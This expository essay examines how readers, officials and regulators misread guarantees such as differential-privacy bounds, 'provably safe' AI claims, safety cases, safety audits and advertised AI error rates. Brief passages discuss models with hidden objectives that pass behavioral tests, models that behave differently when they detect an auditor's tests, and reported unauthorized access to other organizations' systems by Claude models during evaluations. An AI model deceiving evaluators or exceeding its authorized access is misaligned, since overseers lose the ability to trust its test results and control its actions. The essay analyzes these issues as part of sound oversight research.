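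The local version of the table also says that every group "will not be able to see your information". This ignores epsilon. If the method reversed only 1% of a person's answers, hackers would see nearly everything, but the table's wording would be the same. A reader could then get all five statements "right" and still greatly overestimate the protection. The paper avoids the problem by assuming a small epsilon. Dibia and colleagues propose a label that includes epsilon, based on interviews with experts rather than tests on readers.

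People who read about the local model got 1.17 fewer answers right on average than those who read about the central model, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the central model is easier to understand. Each of the five statements says that some group could learn the reader's medical history. All five are false under the local model, while four are true under the central one. Someone who had learned nothing and assumed that everything leaks would score zero for the local model and four for the central one.

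Pictures did worse than tables. In interviews before the survey, Smart and colleagues showed eight people diagrams with a vertical line labeled as a privacy barrier, and five of them called the diagrams confusing. In the central version, the hackers were on the same side of the barrier as the true data, but two of the four people who saw it still said that the barrier would protect their data from hackers. A lock icon overstated the guarantee, and another participant objected to it because published reports always reveal something, so the data is "not completely locked".

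In *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models*, Xiong, Wu and Wang (2022) tested illustrations in two online experiments with 595 people. Animations worked no better than still pictures, and comprehension was poor with both.

In the *Models Matter* survey, how well people thought they understood was only weakly correlated with how well they scored (0.085). The text that combined the disguise comparison with an explanation of the mechanism made people feel that they understood more, but it didn't significantly improve their scores. An organization that tests its wording by asking "Was this clear?" could therefore easily choose the wrong text.

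### Putting epsilon into numbers

None of the explanations in the *Models Matter* survey gave the strength of the protection. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of stating it on 963 people. It asked participants to imagine an employee whose company surveys the staff about their manager. Everyone else will say that the manager supports them, and the manager knows this. The employee wants to answer "no" but fears retaliation. The company will add noise to the number of "no" answers before the manager sees it.

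The true number is 1 if the employee answers "no" and 0 if she stays out of the survey. The noise is a random amount that tends to be larger when epsilon is small. The manager's best strategy is to conclude that she said "no" if the reported number is above one half. If she did say "no", the chance that the manager concludes this is

1 − ½ × e^(−ε/2).

For ε = 0.5, the explanation told participants that if they took part, 61 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe they had said "no", and that if they stayed out, 39 would. For ε = 4, the numbers were 93 and 7. One group read only this text, and another also saw it as a grid of icons. A third group instead saw ten examples of reported numbers, five for each choice, some of them negative or fractional because of the noise.

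Participants answered two true-or-false questions. One asked whether the manager was more likely to suspect them if they said "no", and the other whether the manager was more than twice as likely. Compared with people who saw the sample reports, those who read the text had 4.7 times the odds of a higher score, and those who also saw the icons had 7.6 times the odds. People who saw the sample reports also did worse than a control group whose survey had no privacy protection and for whom the answers were obvious.

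People understood the sample reports least, but were most willing to share after reading them. Their odds of sharing were nearly four times those of people who read a benchmark text that didn't mention epsilon. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by how many people agree to share. Overall, though, people were less willing to share when epsilon was larger, so they did respond to the strength of the protection.

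The two questions are a fairly easy test. A participant who saw "93 out of 100" and "7 out of 100" could answer both by comparing the numbers, without knowing how the protection worked. That comparison may be all someone in the employee's position needs, but it isn't the same as understanding the guarantee.

The numbers also describe an average, not the worst case that the guarantee covers. If the employee says "no", there is a 50% chance that the reported number is 1 or more. Any such report multiplies the manager's odds by the full e^ε. With ε = 4, a manager who started at even odds would then be 98% sure, not 93%. Restating the explanation as "the manager can never be more than 93% sure" would overstate it, even though the explanation itself is correct.

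Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner and Tschorsch (2024), in *From Theory to Comprehension*, compared three wordings of the same epsilon, about 1.1. They asked 90 university students in Germany to imagine a school that surveys its pupils about drug use, and a mother who wants to know whether her son Bob takes drugs. The table shows how well students felt they understood, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many of four questions they answered correctly.

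| What the explanation gave | Felt understanding | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A result is at most 3 times as probable as it would be if Bob didn't use drugs | 0.45 | 43% |
| Bob has a "privacy risk" of 75% | 0.64 | 51% |
| The database stores Bob's true answer with a probability of 75% | 0.65 | 50% |

The two wordings with percentages clearly made students feel that they understood better, but the differences in correct answers could easily be due to chance. The paper acknowledges this in its discussion, yet lists improved objective comprehension from the "privacy risk" wording among its main findings. It also describes a score of 50% as what random guessing would produce. Each question had three options, so guessing would produce about 33%, and the students did somewhat better than that.

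A "privacy risk of 75%" is also easy to misread because it gives no starting point. The mother would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so the guarantee limits the increase to 25 percentage points. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth, in *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, explain the risk as a change from such a starting point. With ε = 0.1, the risk rises from 50% to at most 53%. In their study of 378 people, a picture of the risk combined with an interactive tool for exploring it worked best, as measured by whether people's decisions matched their own privacy concerns rather than whether they could answer questions. Telling people about the risk didn't reduce the number who donated data.

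Every student in the German study also read about k-anonymity, an older method that hides each person in a group of at least k people with the same listed characteristics. They answered about 75% of the questions about it correctly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one question was about the effect of a higher "privacy parameter". A higher k strengthens protection but a higher epsilon weakens it, so students who gave the same answer for both methods got one wrong.

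The students' preference is more troubling. When those who had read either wording with percentages were asked which method better prevents a leak, k-anonymity was the more popular answer. The explanation said that Bob "remains hidden" in a group of four, but three of those four pupils used drugs in the example data, so his mother could already be 75% sure that he did. If all four had used drugs, she could have been certain. K-anonymity is easier to understand partly because it guarantees less, and an explanation that people find clear can still give them too much confidence.

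### Readers with training

Training helps less than one might expect. In 2014, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues showed 120 psychology researchers and 442 students a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, with six false statements about what it meant. Both groups accepted more than three of the statements on average. More than half of the researchers agreed that there was a 95% probability that the true average lay between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers did hardly better than the students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, and researchers with more experience in statistics did no better than the others.

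Some of the six statements are wrong only by a strict standard. One is that "we can be 95% confident" that the average lies in the interval, a wording many textbooks use. The strict standard still matters for a bounded-risk claim about an AI agent, because a reader who takes the 95% as the chance that this agent is safe may overestimate or underestimate that chance, depending on how many of the tested agents were unsafe.

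Anyone relying on a formal proof has to check that its specification is correct. In 2023, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann tested whether people can do this. Their 62 participants included some who already knew formal methods. Participants received sets of rules for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. They had to decide whether the rules would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task.

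Participants were right only 45% of the time. They tended to approve the specifications they saw, so they did better on good ones than on faulty ones. Approving a faulty specification is the more dangerous error, because a proof doesn't check whether its specification is right. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. The test was hard, though, because participants had just learned the game, and engineers who check a system they know well may do better.

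People can also misunderstand mathematical definitions of fairness. One of these, demographic parity, requires a system to give favorable decisions to different groups at the same rate. In 2020, Debjani Saha and colleagues reported two online surveys, of 147 and 349 people, that tested whether members of the public could apply such rules to cases like hiring. Some participants answered according to their own idea of fairness instead of the rule they were given. Those who understood a rule better tended to like it less. People may therefore approve of a "provably fair" system partly because they imagine a different guarantee.

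### Words for probability

Many official documents express risks in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines such terms numerically, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries, speaking 17 languages, read sentences containing these terms. Readers generally chose probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the sentence gave the numerical range next to the term, their answers were closer to the official meaning, and they distinguished better between the terms.

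This error usually weakens a safety claim. If an agency calls a failure "very unlikely", meaning less than 10%, many readers will imagine a higher risk. Using the phrase for a bound such as 1 in 1,000 loses even more information, because it also covers 1 in 11. Adding the number corrects this, but the number's conditions are needed too. From "very unlikely (less than 1 in 1,000)", readers can't tell whether the figure applies to one task or to a year of use.

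So some readers expect too much protection and others too little, and the experiments can't show which error is more common because their questions limit which errors can appear. Under the local model, for instance, all five statements in the *Models Matter* survey were false, so a participant could only err by expecting too little protection. A fair comparison would need questions that readers could get wrong equally easily in either direction.

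### Who took part

Most participants were online workers in the United States or students, and most made decisions about an invented situation. They also read more carefully than most people do. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro made participants in their second survey spend at least a minute on the explanation and removed people who failed a simple check. In the German study, 249 students responded, but the analysis covers only the 90 who got far enough and passed the checks. Ordinary readers of a privacy notice probably understand less than these participants did.

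None of these experiments focused on officials or journalists, whose misreadings can reach thousands of people. They also measured how well people understood what they read rather than how they retold it. Nanayakkara and colleagues asked participants to describe the protection in their own words, but used the answers only as background and didn't count how many overstated or understated the protection.

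There seems to be no published experiment on how people read a guarantee about AI safety, such as a bound on an agent's failure rate or a theorem about debate. The capture-the-flag study is probably the closest. The results on differential privacy apply best to problems that both kinds of text share, such as leaving out whom the protection covers or giving a probability without a baseline. They are a weaker guide to how people read conditions that privacy notices rarely contain, such as "for tasks of the tested kind" or "if training comes close to the best possible play".

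## How officials have used proofs and risk bounds

None of those experiments focused on officials, who often must act on guarantees that others proved. In its guardrail release, NIST overstated the theorem it was announcing. Agencies also rely on guarantees when they publish statistics, fund research and write rules. People who object to these uses may have misread the guarantee, or they may understand it and want a different policy.

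### Noise in the 2020 census

In July 2018, the US Census Bureau asked the people who use its data which figures they needed. According to Bouk and boyd's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, the request didn't mention that it was meant to prepare for a massive change in how the Bureau produces data. A month later, the Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, wrote on a government blog that the Bureau needed to "modernize" its protection of people's answers with "formal privacy" methods, meaning differential privacy.

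The most detailed account of the dispute is *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2026), an essay that first appeared in 2022. It draws on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews. The essay attributes a view to a group only when there were at least three examples and few if any counterexamples, and 54 people involved in the dispute saw drafts. This is careful qualitative work, but it can't show how common each view was. One of the two authors contributes to an open-source project on differential privacy.

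The Bureau's scientists saw the change as mainly technical. The Bureau had been altering census data since 1990, partly by "swapping" households that stood out with households in nearby areas. It kept the details secret because revealing them would have weakened the protection, so outsiders couldn't tell how much error the swapping caused. An agency that uses differential privacy can publish its full method. The scientists expected users to appreciate this, and they released code to help.

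Many users hadn't known that the Census Bureau already altered its data, so they thought it was about to start putting errors into the census. When the Bureau asked which data they needed most, they answered that they needed all of it. This documented misreading concerned how the old census worked rather than differential privacy.

The same misreading affected the tests of the new system. The Bureau ran its confidential 2010 records through the system and published the results. Its own staff could compare the output with those records, but outsiders had only the published 2010 figures, which already contained the effects of swapping. Differences that outsiders blamed on the new system could therefore have come from swapping. When the Bureau explained that the published figures had never been the true counts, many users became angrier, because the Bureau had spent decades asking them to trust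 those figures.

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, defend their earlier analysis, which found that the new system would affect the drawing of electoral districts. They point out that swapping didn't change the total population of any census block, the smallest area in the data, so the published totals were as good a benchmark as the confidential ones. They also argue that misunderstanding alone can't explain the dispute, because more privacy means less accurate data. That seems right, since someone who understood differential privacy perfectly could still prefer accurate block counts.

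### What the noise did to small places

Differential privacy limits what published figures reveal about any one person, but it doesn't guarantee that the figures are accurate. The random noise it adds can turn a small count into a negative number or a fraction. The Census Bureau's other computer systems needed whole numbers of people, and the Bureau also expected negative populations to upset lawyers and judges, so it "post-processed" the noisy figures into ordinary counts. Much of the trouble with the census figures came from this later step.

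As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 blocks have one resident each, and the noise is equally likely to add 2 or subtract 2. Half the blocks come out at 3 and half at −1. The average is still 1, so the noise is unbiased. If the Bureau then replaces every −1 with 0, the average rises to 1.5, and the blocks appear to have 1,500 residents. The Bureau published exact state totals, so it would have to subtract the extra 500 people from larger places in the same state. As boyd and Sarathy report, early versions of the system did inflate the populations of small areas.

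The Bureau reduced such errors by using less noise, which meant a larger epsilon. The final value for the redistricting data was 19.61. The formula for differential privacy then allows an observer's odds about one person to change by a factor of up to e^19.61, or about 330 million, apart from a tiny allowance for rare events. This is the worst case for all the published tables combined, and a single table reveals much less. But the statement "the census uses differential privacy" suggests far more protection than this epsilon guarantees.

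A paid expert witness in a lawsuit over the census told the press that "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless". Specialists in differential privacy asked for the noisy figures from before post-processing so they could judge for themselves. Some lawyers feared that a second set of numbers, some of them negative, would complicate redistricting, and releasing the Bureau's internal calculations might have disclosed sensitive information about some groups. The specialists would not fully endorse the system without the noisy figures, so by making the data look familiar, the Bureau also lost its most qualified defenders.

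Kenny and colleagues add that anyone can predict many people's race quite accurately from their surname and address, even if the census data satisfy differential privacy. Differential privacy limits only how much a person's own record can affect the published results. The claim "Nobody can learn your race from the census" would therefore be too strong at any epsilon.

### Alabama's lawsuit

According to the court's opinion in *The State of Alabama v. United States Department of Commerce* (2021), the state of Alabama, a congressman and two voters asked a federal court on March 10, 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy. They also wanted the redistricting data by March 31. Ballotpedia quotes the state's claim that the Bureau would "intentionally skew the population tabulations" and so deny Alabama accurate information about where its people live.

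The word "intentionally" is correct. "Skew" suggests an error that leans in one direction, which fairly describes the post-processing, as the example of the 1,000 blocks shows, but not the noise. The state's complaint about accuracy was therefore partly right, although the old data weren't exact either.

Arguments in court are also weak evidence of what officials believe. Judge Kevin Newsom (2021) wrote in a concurring opinion that the plaintiffs' explanation of their challenge had "morphed" during the case, apparently to get around procedural obstacles.

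On June 29, the court refused to block the new method. According to the American Redistricting Project, it dismissed several claims because the plaintiffs lacked standing or had sued too early. TribLive's *Census Bureau dodges challenge to controversial privacy tool* reports that these included claims about inaccurate data and the constitution, but that claims that the Bureau had broken the rules for making such decisions could go ahead. WFDD (2021) reported that Alabama's attorney general told NPR the state would decide what to do after analyzing the data due in August. The plaintiffs dropped the case in September, so, as with the VIPER chip, no judge had to decide whether the mathematics supported what people said about it.

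Supporters of the Bureau also simplified the outcome. EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief in favor of differential privacy. The headline of its *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Census Privacy Protections* (2021) could easily give readers the impression that the court had approved the method, though EPIC explains below it that the court denied a preliminary injunction.

EPIC also says that attacks on published census data can identify tens of millions of people. According to figures Abowd presented in 2019, the Bureau's experimental attack attached names to about 138 million reconstructed records, and about 52 million of those names were correct. An outsider would have been right 38% of the time and would not have known which matches were correct. The risk was real, but "can identify" makes the attack sound more certain than it was.

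### "Provably safe" AI

Officials have also heard that AI itself could come with a proof of safety. In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose building AI that provably meets requirements set by humans. In the subtitle, they call this "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI whose general abilities at least equal a person's.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper led by David Dalrymple, defines the guarantee more narrowly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense by one of its co-authors, describes three components:

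- a world model, which predicts what would happen as a result of each possible output of the AI
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen
- a verifier, which checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model, and with what probability.

"Safe" here means that the AI meets the specification under the model's assumptions. If the specification omits a type of harm, or the model omits a way of causing harm, the proof may be valid even though the AI is dangerous.

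Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that researchers would eventually develop AI that is "provably safe and beneficial", and that governments could then require it. He was describing a distant goal and had only a few minutes, but a senator without training in formal methods could easily have taken this as a promise about the real world rather than about a model of it. There seems to be no evidence on how the senators took it.

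Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro all co-authored the 2024 paper, so the stronger wording probably comes from leaving out the model and the specification rather than from a different idea of what a proof can do.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency chose wording closer to the paper's when it set up its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. In 2024 the agency described the aim as "quantitative safety guarantees" like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. "Quantitative" implies a number, such as a limit on the probability of an accident, rather than a promise that accidents can't happen. But the comparison may mislead officials, because confidence in aircraft rests on decades of tests, inspections and accident investigations as well as on calculations, and a new AI system has no such record.

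### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, the best-known critic of these proposals, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees against the major threats from AI are not coming soon. His basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats are physical. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Dickson writes that they proved properties of the code but nothing about the landing itself, which a short circuit could still have caused to fail.

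He also doubts that anyone can build good enough models. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating the tens of trillions of cells in a human body for years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was an achievement. A simulation would also need accurate data about its starting point. Dickson expects AI to help with this only after it has become dangerous.

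The reply to the first objection is that a model can be incomplete and still be true. A model that says only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't predict the exact temperature, but if the statement is correct, a proof can rely on it. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps for some things that couldn't. With such a model, a precise starting point also matters less. A monitor can compare the model with events as they occur and hand control to a simpler, safer system if the two disagree.

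This answers the claim that every model is useless because every model is imperfect, but it doesn't show that useful models exist for the hardest cases. A model that allowed the temperature to be anything up to 1,000 degrees would almost certainly be true, but researchers could prove little about safety with it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether researchers can make models of biology or human society that are both loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful.

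Part of the argument is about what the specification should say. Tegmark and Omohundro mention DNA synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires checking against a list rather than simulating a body. Dickson criticizes the far harder goal of proving that a synthesizer can't make anything harmful. A newspaper could describe either result as "provably safe DNA synthesis".

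Dickson also writes that advocates mostly expect proofs of "failure rates of 0%". The reply calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, and distinguishes several types of guarantee. One type is a plain yes or no, such as a proof that two subsystems will never run at the same time. Another limits a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats during use. A third ensures only that an estimate will become correct if a computer runs long enough.

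The reply's example of the third type gives a limit on the chance of the system "existing in the safe zone". The word should evidently be "exiting", because as printed the guarantee would be that the system is rarely safe.

Both sides are partly right about what advocates claimed. Dickson's reading fits some of the language in the 2023 paper, but the 2024 paper explicitly allows for limits on probabilities. On policy, the reply argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, although it may not succeed. That is consistent with everything Dickson says about the difficulties.

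Officials also need to take care when they restate a guarantee of the second type. The limit holds only if the model is sound, so the total risk also depends on the chance that the model is unsound, as in the formula from Ord and colleagues.

The period a guarantee covers also matters. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods. According to the reply, operators could shut a system down unless they can verify it again for the next period. That works, but a limit of 1% per day still allows a 97% chance of at least one failure in a year.

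### Thresholds in rules and company frameworks

Laws and company policies on AI require companies to show that risks are acceptable, but rarely require a proof. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk and decide which they consider acceptable. Before releasing one of the most powerful models, they must explain to regulators why its risks are acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed, and under which foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. The last requirement is unusually good because it makes companies state their assumptions along with their conclusion.

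Company frameworks usually set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. A model above the threshold may be acceptable if it has enough safeguards, and staying below it doesn't necessarily make a model safe. The threshold isn't a bounded-risk claim because it doesn't include a probability that someone will get hurt.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents. They argue that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Companies mostly offer behavioral tests, which show only what a model does during testing.

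Suppose there's a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with one would always behave well in tests, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%, no matter how many tests it passes. If the tests would expose such a model half of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. "Cannot verify" is therefore a fair description of behavioral tests, but "tells us nothing" is too strong, because the tests provide some evidence unless the model would deceive perfectly.

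Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as those about bias or how well a model performs under specified changes to its input. Tests can also show that a model *has* a dangerous ability, since one success is enough.

But the paper overstates what some of the laws require. It says that Article 14 of the AI Act requires human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but the article requires the company to supply the system in a way that enables them to do so. Article 55, another of the paper's main examples, requires companies to test the most powerful models and to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to show that a model has no hidden objectives. The paper itself distinguishes between complying with a law and verifying the safety claim behind it, so it is really criticizing the assumption that a company that complies has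 also verified the claim.

It proposes giving outside testers access to the inside of models. In one experiment it cites, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the detectors would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest answers. That would be valuable, but an error rate measured under test conditions wouldn't prove that a model never deceives anyone. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap.

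### The dispute over safety cases

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their frameworks. Britain introduced such arguments in its nuclear industry in 1965 and later used them for railways, military equipment and other dangerous technology. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the safety cases AI researchers have developed differ too much from this tradition to share its credibility.

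Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly assess whether a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. They give the example of aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. A full safety case for AI would also cover, for instance, the choice of training data and how the company is organized.

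They also find gaps in the arguments. One published template includes the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and places test results directly beneath it. A proper safety case would explain why those results support the claim. It would probably also have to weaken the claim, because a system that fails to carry out a set of test attacks could still pose some risk.

Feakins and colleagues also identify one probable misreading. Another group of AI researchers had written that under British military standards from 1997, evaluators "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. But the ministry's guidance covers the whole life of a system, including its years in service. The mistake would be easier to understand if the researchers had met safety cases only in the AI literature, although the paper can't establish that they had.

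Safety cases have gone wrong in their traditional uses too. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that there is little evidence that safety cases work, and that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook signs that it isn't.

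Tradition isn't the only reason to use safety cases for AI. A safety case also puts the claim, evidence and assumptions in writing, so critics can attack each one separately. The debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a good example, because it showed that its argument would fail if a single bad action could be catastrophic. A press release that called the same system "safe" would have hidden this limitation.

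Feakins and colleagues also want companies to keep pursuing safety cases. They consider the existing tests rigorous and potentially an important part of a better safety case, which they outline for two dangers: deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. They therefore disagree with the AI researchers mostly about method. Better arguments would inform but not settle the policy questions of whether a government should require safety cases and how much risk it should accept.

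### What the auditors could report

On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) nevertheless says it "mandates" the four layers.

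The same article says the auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". On December 3 the White House announced deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the new description, which gives the companies until December 31 to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety".

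The phrase "to monitor model safety" could apply to the auditor or only to the internal team. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) uses both readings. In the title, the auditors have the task, but in the article's list of deadlines, only the team does. If the phrase applies to the auditor, the job is much bigger than the one in the accord, because controls can work as intended and still be weak. If a company intends to check one in ten of its agents' actions, and does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended even though nobody checks the other nine.

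Another word changed between the two documents: the controls were to ensure that models don't access technical systems in "unintended" ways in September, and in "unexpected" ways in December. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during evaluations. After these, a fifth case would hardly be unexpected, so the December wording might not cover it even if the access was unintended.

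Within the accord's terms, auditors could still report useful things. The findings in this table are invented.

| Possible finding | What it would support | What would be too strong |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring ran during every training run this year | the company followed its own procedure | "The company catches dangerous models" |
| The monitoring detected all 299 violations that the auditor staged | with 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind | "Almost nothing gets past the monitoring" |
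| The company fixed every problem that its internal team had reported | it acts on the problems it finds | "The model has no known problems" |

The second finding is a bounded-risk claim, subject to the usual conditions. The staged violations have to resemble real ones, and a model that can detect an auditor's tests may behave differently at other times.

Financial auditors have long struggled with readers who expect more from an audit than it provides. Seth and Sankarapu mention this as a forerunner of the problem they describe. An audit gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, but investors may take it as a sign that the company is sound. The phrase "independently audited for safety" can lead readers to make the same mistake.

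Much will depend on details the companies haven't announced. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and that the board committees will only "aim" to meet by January 31, 2027. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to those committees, and no commitment on Stan's list requires publishing them. The public may therefore see only what each company chooses to say about its audit, and consumer-protection agencies could then ask the company to back up those statements.

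## What regulators found behind advertised error rates

Consumer-protection agencies have challenged several technology companies over a number or a technical term in their advertising. The numbers came from tests rather than proofs, but as with a proved guarantee, buyers couldn't interpret the claim without a detail the company had left out.

### A "severe hallucination rate" for hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, and said it guaranteed the low rate in its contracts (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The press release also gives the rate as "<.001", which is the same figure if .001 is a fraction (1 in 1,000) rather than a percentage.

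Later advertising gave the rate as "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case. A limit of .001% is a hundred times lower than a limit of .001. The table shows how many errors each version allows if the rate is per summary.

| Figure | Limit | Severe errors allowed in a million summaries |
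|---|---|---|
| Press release, August 2023 | 0.1%, or "<.001" | 1,000 |
| Later advertising | "<.001%", or "<1 per 100,000" | 10 |
| Chief executive's forecast, August 2023 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The software may have improved that much, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. But the release doesn't give the number of summaries checked. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. A doctor quoted in the release says clinicians rarely edited the summaries, but busy clinicians can miss errors or leave them uncorrected.

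An error rate "per 100,000" is also unclear unless the unit is stated. The chief executive's forecast was per summary, but the advertised figure could have been per statement. If a summary contained 20 statements, 1 error per 100,000 statements would allow a severe error in 1 of every 5,000 summaries. The average patient had about 14 summaries, so up to 1 patient in 360 could be affected.

The definition of "severe" is also missing. Omitting a penicillin allergy from a summary is probably a severe error, but giving the wrong admission date may not be. Pieces used its own classification. It was right that the industry had no common one, but this made a published definition more necessary. *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, from Fierce Healthcare, links one of the two advertised figures to "critical" hallucinations and the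 other to "severe" ones. Readers could not tell from the figures how the two categories differed.

### What Texas alleged and what Pieces agreed to

On September 18, 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. The announcement calls the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and says they may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety, but doesn't give a corrected rate.

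Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. In The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company says the attorney general's announcement misrepresents the agreement, which concerns how Pieces reported its hallucination rate and doesn't mention the safety of its products. Without the definitions and test results, outsiders can't judge whether the rate was accurate.

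Under the agreement, whenever Pieces advertises an error rate during a five-year period, it must disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about the software's known limitations and the misuses that could cause harm. Pieces didn't have to pay a penalty.

People then restated the settlement too. The Attorney General's release treats "error rate" and "severe hallucination rate" as the same thing, and The HIPAA Journal reports that Pieces claimed an error rate below 1 per 100,000. Omitting "severe" makes the company appear to have promised more than it did. Texas Scorecard reports that the investigation found the number "was inaccurate", omitting the state's "likely". WilmerHale writes that the claims "led" four hospitals to hand over patient data, though the state's announcement doesn't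 claim that the advertising caused this. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* includes a correction because its first headline had indicated a lawsuit.

### 98% accurate on academic text

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising. Its *Complaint* against the company Workado concerns a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

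Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results. The 98.3% accuracy figure came from tests on academic text. On a mix of non-academic human and AI writing, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

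Workado's advertised number was a real result, but it came from a test on the wrong kind of text. Its customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, sometimes from AI models other than ChatGPT. Workado left out this mismatch and made the omission worse by advertising that the tool had learned from blog posts and Wikipedia.

It also advertised that the tool would "even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". The complaint defines accuracy as the share of texts classified correctly, so every such flag counts as an error.

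### The FTC's coin toss

The FTC overstated its case when it announced the proposed settlement in April 2025. Its press release gives the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53% and quotes an official who said it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% was the share of AI-written texts that the model detected, and accuracy also depends on how often it correctly identifies human writing.

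If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% accuracy on AI texts come from the same test, and that test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about 95.8% of the human texts, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. Out of 1,000 texts of each kind, it would flag 532 by AI and 42 by people, while a coin flip would flag about 500 of each. In that population, a flag would be fairly good evidence that AI wrote a text. A clean result would be much weaker evidence that a person did, since 468 of the AI texts would also pass.

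The complaint makes the coin comparison more carefully, for a customer who wants to know only whether a piece of AI-written marketing will be detected. For that customer, 53.2% is the relevant figure. The FTC's official analysis, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), also correctly limits the 53% to non-academic AI-generated text.

The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. The company must keep the test data, the reasons those data suit the expected use, and any tables that count each type of right and wrong answer. Those records would show the mismatch in the test population and the difference between 53.2% and 74.5%.

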